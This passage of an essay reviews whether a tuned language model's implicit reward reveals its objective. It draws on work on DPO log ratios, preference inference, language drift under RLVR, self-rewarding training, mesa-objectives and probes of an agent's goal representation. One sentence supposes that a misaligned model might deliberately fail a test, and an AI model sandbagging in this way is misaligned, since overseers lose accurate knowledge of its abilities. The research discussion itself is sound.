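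With a uniform reference, the implicit reward would reflect all of the tuned model's preferences, including those it inherited from the original model. In the running example, one of these is the preference for B over C, which the labellers did not share.

For real text, a "uniform" reference could give the same probability to every response or to every next token. For example, a model might assign a probability of 0.5 to every token in two fluent responses, one of 100 tokens and the other of 200. If every response has the same reference probability, the shorter one has the higher log ratio, by 69. If every next token has the same reference probability and the vocabulary has 152,064 tokens, the longer response has the higher log ratio, by 1,124. The choice between these supposedly neutral references therefore determines whether the model appears to value brevity or length.

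Training also did not penalise distance from either of these references, so the log ratio no longer estimates the reward behind the training data. The objection therefore holds against the claim that the implicit reward is the objective of the whole model. It matters less for comparisons between versions, because subtracting their log ratios cancels a shared reference.

### Aims and abilities

A chess player who loses may have tried to win and played badly, or tried to lose and played well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the same ambiguity exists for any behaviour. They divide an agent into a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the agent's skills, mistakes and biases. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward,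 even if only by ignoring the reward and always behaving that way.

They prove that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. An absurd one, such as a reward of zero for everything plus a planner that just produces the behaviour, needs hardly more than that, so no explanation can be much simpler. Reversing both the sign of the reward and the planner, so that it seeks out the worst option, gives another explanation of about the same length, in which the agent wants the opposite of what it seemed to want.

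The DPO reading of a language model avoids this by assuming a planner that perfectly maximises the reward minus the KL penalty. But a planner that minimised the reward under the same penalty would also produce version 1 in the running example if A's reward were −ln 2 instead of ln 2. The goal-directedness score also doesn't distinguish maximising a reward from minimising it, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always gets it.

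The best reply is that we know more about a language model than its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring a reward requires assumptions that observing behaviour cannot provide. Nobody knows quite what to assume about people, but developers choose how to train a model, and their records show whether training rewarded or punished a response and whether it used a KL penalty. This information rules out the reversed explanation for most purposes.

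However, training records don't show how much of a change comes from better skills. Suppose version 1 answers 40% of a set of arithmetic problems correctly and version 2 answers 60%. With version 1 as the reference and β = 1, correct answers have a relative implicit reward 0.81 higher than wrong ones. The log ratio is the same whether version 2 puts more weight on being correct or has just become better at arithmetic.

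### When only the language changes

Training can also change how a model writes without changing what earns reward. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) studies this in reinforcement learning with verifiable reward (RLVR), which in the paper's setting gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The reward doesn't depend on the working-out, so the wording there can change freely. In one of the paper's examples, a model wrote about the cost of a dog when the question was about the cost of grooming it.

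One study trained three small base models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using either RLVR or, for comparison, supervised fine-tuning on written solutions. It ran each combination of model and method with five random seeds. To measure how readable the models' written reasoning was, it gave parts of that reasoning, without the question, to three other small models and had them guess the original model's final answer.

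The table shows the difference in readability between RLVR and supervised fine-tuning, summed over the partial texts. Negative numbers mean the RLVR texts were harder to follow. In the last column, the readers were the other runs of the same model trained with the same method.

| Model | RLVR accuracy | Supervised accuracy | Readability to other models | Readability to sister runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
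| Llama 3.2 1B | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

RLVR made Llama's and Gemma's reasoning harder to follow, even when Sullivan and Koller compared checkpoints with similar accuracy. Sister runs also had more trouble with each other's texts, which suggests that each run's language had changed differently. Qwen's language hardly drifted. It could already solve many of the problems, and much of its improvement came from learning to stop after answering.

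The sister runs had the same reward, training problems and starting model, and similar accuracy, but they ended up writing differently. This is a problem for anyone who reads the log ratio as an objective. Sullivan and Koller did not compute log ratios, but if ten words in a solution are each 20 times as likely under one run as under another, they would add about 30 to the log ratio. In the arithmetic example, going from 40% to 60% accuracy added only 0.81.

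The evidence is limited to one dataset and three very small models, and the models that read their texts were just as small. Gemma was right only 12% of the time after RLVR, so some of its texts may have been hard to follow because the reasoning was poor.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting language drift limits the reward a model can reach, and suggest that readable reasoning may have to suffer as models improve. The theorem is too weak to support this suggestion, because their definition of drift covers the answer as well as the reasoning. They define drift as KL(human ‖ model), the KL divergence with samples drawn from human text. Suppose people get a question right 60% of the time, and a model gets it right 99.9999% of the time with reasoning that reads exactly like a person's. The model has then drifted by 4.85 nats, only because it almost never makes the mistakes that people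 make. The definition mixes ability with style, as the log ratio does.

### A check with matched prompts

One can partly separate aims from abilities by giving both versions each prompt in two forms. One form is the ordinary request, and the other also asks explicitly for the behaviour in question. If version 2 cites sources more often on ordinary requests, but both versions can cite them equally well when asked, the change is probably one of inclination. If version 2 is also much better when asked, skill is the more likely explanation. The figures in this table are invented:

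| What changed | Prompt | Version 1 cites a correct source | Version 2 cites a correct source | Difference in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclination | Ordinary | 30% | 60% | 1.25 |
| Inclination | Explicit request | 95% | 96% | 0.23 |
| Skill | Ordinary | 30% | 60% | 1.25 |
| Skill | Explicit request | 35% | 65% | 1.24 |

Someone who looked only at ordinary prompts would see the same change in both cases. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a related method by Everitt and colleagues, which estimates an agent's abilities in controlled settings, works out the best behaviour possible with those abilities, and compares this with what the agent does.

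One can reduce the effect of language drift by putting the same written reasoning in both versions' prompts and computing log ratios for the final answer alone. The reasoning should come from a person or from both versions in equal parts, because a version may have trouble following another version's text. This method doesn't measure preferences about how to reason, which may also matter.

Explicit requests have a weakness too, because version 2 may simply have become more obedient. More worryingly, a system with misaligned goals might deliberately fail a test when failing serves those goals, as Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. A behavioural check like this one could then wrongly suggest that the model lacks the skill being tested.

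### Two rewards from one network

If the implicit reward were the model's objective, one might expect the model's own judgements to agree with it. Zhou and colleagues tested this with self-rewarding training, in which a model writes several responses to each prompt, scores them itself, and is then trained with DPO on the resulting preferences. After each of three rounds, they compared two ways of choosing the better response in a pair, using the implicit reward and prompting the model to rate the responses.

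| Round | Disagreement on pairs used in the last round of training | Disagreement on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 49.5% |
| 2 | 48.6% | 50.3% |
| 3 | 48.3% | 52.5% |

The two rewards disagreed about half the time, as unrelated rewards would. But the model was also a very poor judge, so this is weak evidence that the network has two conflicting objectives. On parts of RewardBench, the Mistral-7B version judged correctly about 50% of the time, and a version that started from the stronger Mistral-7B-Instruct about 60%. A judge that guesses at random disagrees with any other reward on half of all pairs. Even a judge with 60% accuracy would disagree on 46% of pairs with an implicit reward that had 70% accuracy and made independent errors.

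The results on the training pairs also suggest noise. The previous version's judgements supplied the labels for these pairs, and Zhou and colleagues note that the implicit reward usually stays close to the labels it learned from. So the disagreement on these pairs mostly means that the model's judgements differed from the previous version's.

Still, it isn't clear which reward would be "the" objective if the two disagreed after better training. The same network also provides other scores, and in Liu, Liu and Cohan's experiments, the implicit reward and the policy's own probabilities often favoured different responses. The implicit reward measures what tuning made more likely, the policy's probabilities measure what the model tends to write, and a third score is the rating the model gives when someone asks for one.

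These may all be imperfect measures of a single underlying preference. Zhou and colleagues trained a model to make its implicit reward and its judgements agree, and ran DPO only on pairs where they did. After three rounds, its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 24.9%, compared with 10.7% for ordinary self-rewarding training. Pairs on which the two rewards agreed also had more accurate labels. This shows that the two rewards contain complementary information about response quality. It is much weaker evidence that they measure one thing inside the network, because training pushed them to agree.

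### A description of behaviour or a goal inside the network?

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish behavioural objectives from mesa-objectives. A behavioural objective is what a system's behaviour appears to optimise, or more exactly the reward that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. A mesa-objective is a criterion that the system itself contains and uses to choose between possible outputs. Only an optimiser has a mesa-objective, and they call a system an optimiser only if it internally searches for options that score well on an objective it represents explicitly.

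The implicit reward is a behavioural objective. Whether a network is an optimiser depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its inputs and outputs, so even exact log ratios for every possible response could not settle the question. However, Hubinger and colleagues think an optimiser is more likely to have a meaningful behavioural objective, so a simple reward that predicts behaviour on new prompts is some evidence for a goal inside the network.

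The difference matters most in unfamiliar situations. In their example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" fit its training equally well, and only a maze with blue doors and other red objects can tell the two goals apart. Similarly, a log ratio on prompts that resemble the training data can't distinguish between objectives that fit that data equally well. On new prompts, it shows what the model does but doesn't explain why.

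Suppose two language models learn to cite sources during tuning. The first represents several possible answers and picks the one with the best support. The second has learned to write "according to" after a medical claim. Their log ratios could be almost identical on ordinary medical questions. If a user asked for answers without the phrase "according to", the first model would probably cite its sources another way, while the second might stop citing them.

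Telling which kind of network one has requires looking inside it. Arghal and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, while it moved through a grid towards a goal square. They trained probes, which are small networks, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activations. The probes identified roughly 70% of the squares correctly. They usually placed the goal close to its true position, but often marked neighbouring squares as the goal too.

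About 58% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid would have been right on the reconstructed one, so many apparent failures to pursue the goal may have come from an imprecise representation of the goal's location. Another probe correctly predicted the model's next move 66% of the time from its activations just after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing.

This shows that information about the goal is present in the network, but a model can contain information without using it. To test whether the model uses it, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the activations with ones from a grid in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else. Replacing a single layer's activations at the positions where the probes had worked did not change the model's moves. Replacing all layers at once changed them, both at the tokens that describe the grid and just before the move. But replacing every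 layer at the grid tokens is close to showing the model a different grid, so that effect is weak evidence that the network has a separate representation of its goal.

The prompt in this experiment also stated the goal, whereas no prompt mentions a preference acquired in tuning. The model did show some signs of acquired leanings. With a useless key on the grid, it picked the key up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that keys usually mean progress in the games the model had read about. A reward fitted to these moves would include a value for keys, but a simple association could produce the same moves without any goal of collecting keys.

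Rajcic and Søgaard point out that a probe, like a behavioural measure, may not distinguish a goal from a slightly more specific version of it. The probe's results also depend on which systems its developers chose as examples of having the goal.

Better evidence for an internal goal would come from interventions. Log ratios can suggest which rewards to look for. If a simple reward, such as a preference for cited sources, predicts a model's log ratios, a researcher could look for a quantity in the activations that tracks this reward across possible responses before the model commits to one. If the quantity represents a goal, reducing it should make the model cite less in every format and on subjects absent from tuning, without impairing its ability to cite on request. If the effect appeared only with familiar phrases, a learned habit would be the better explanation.
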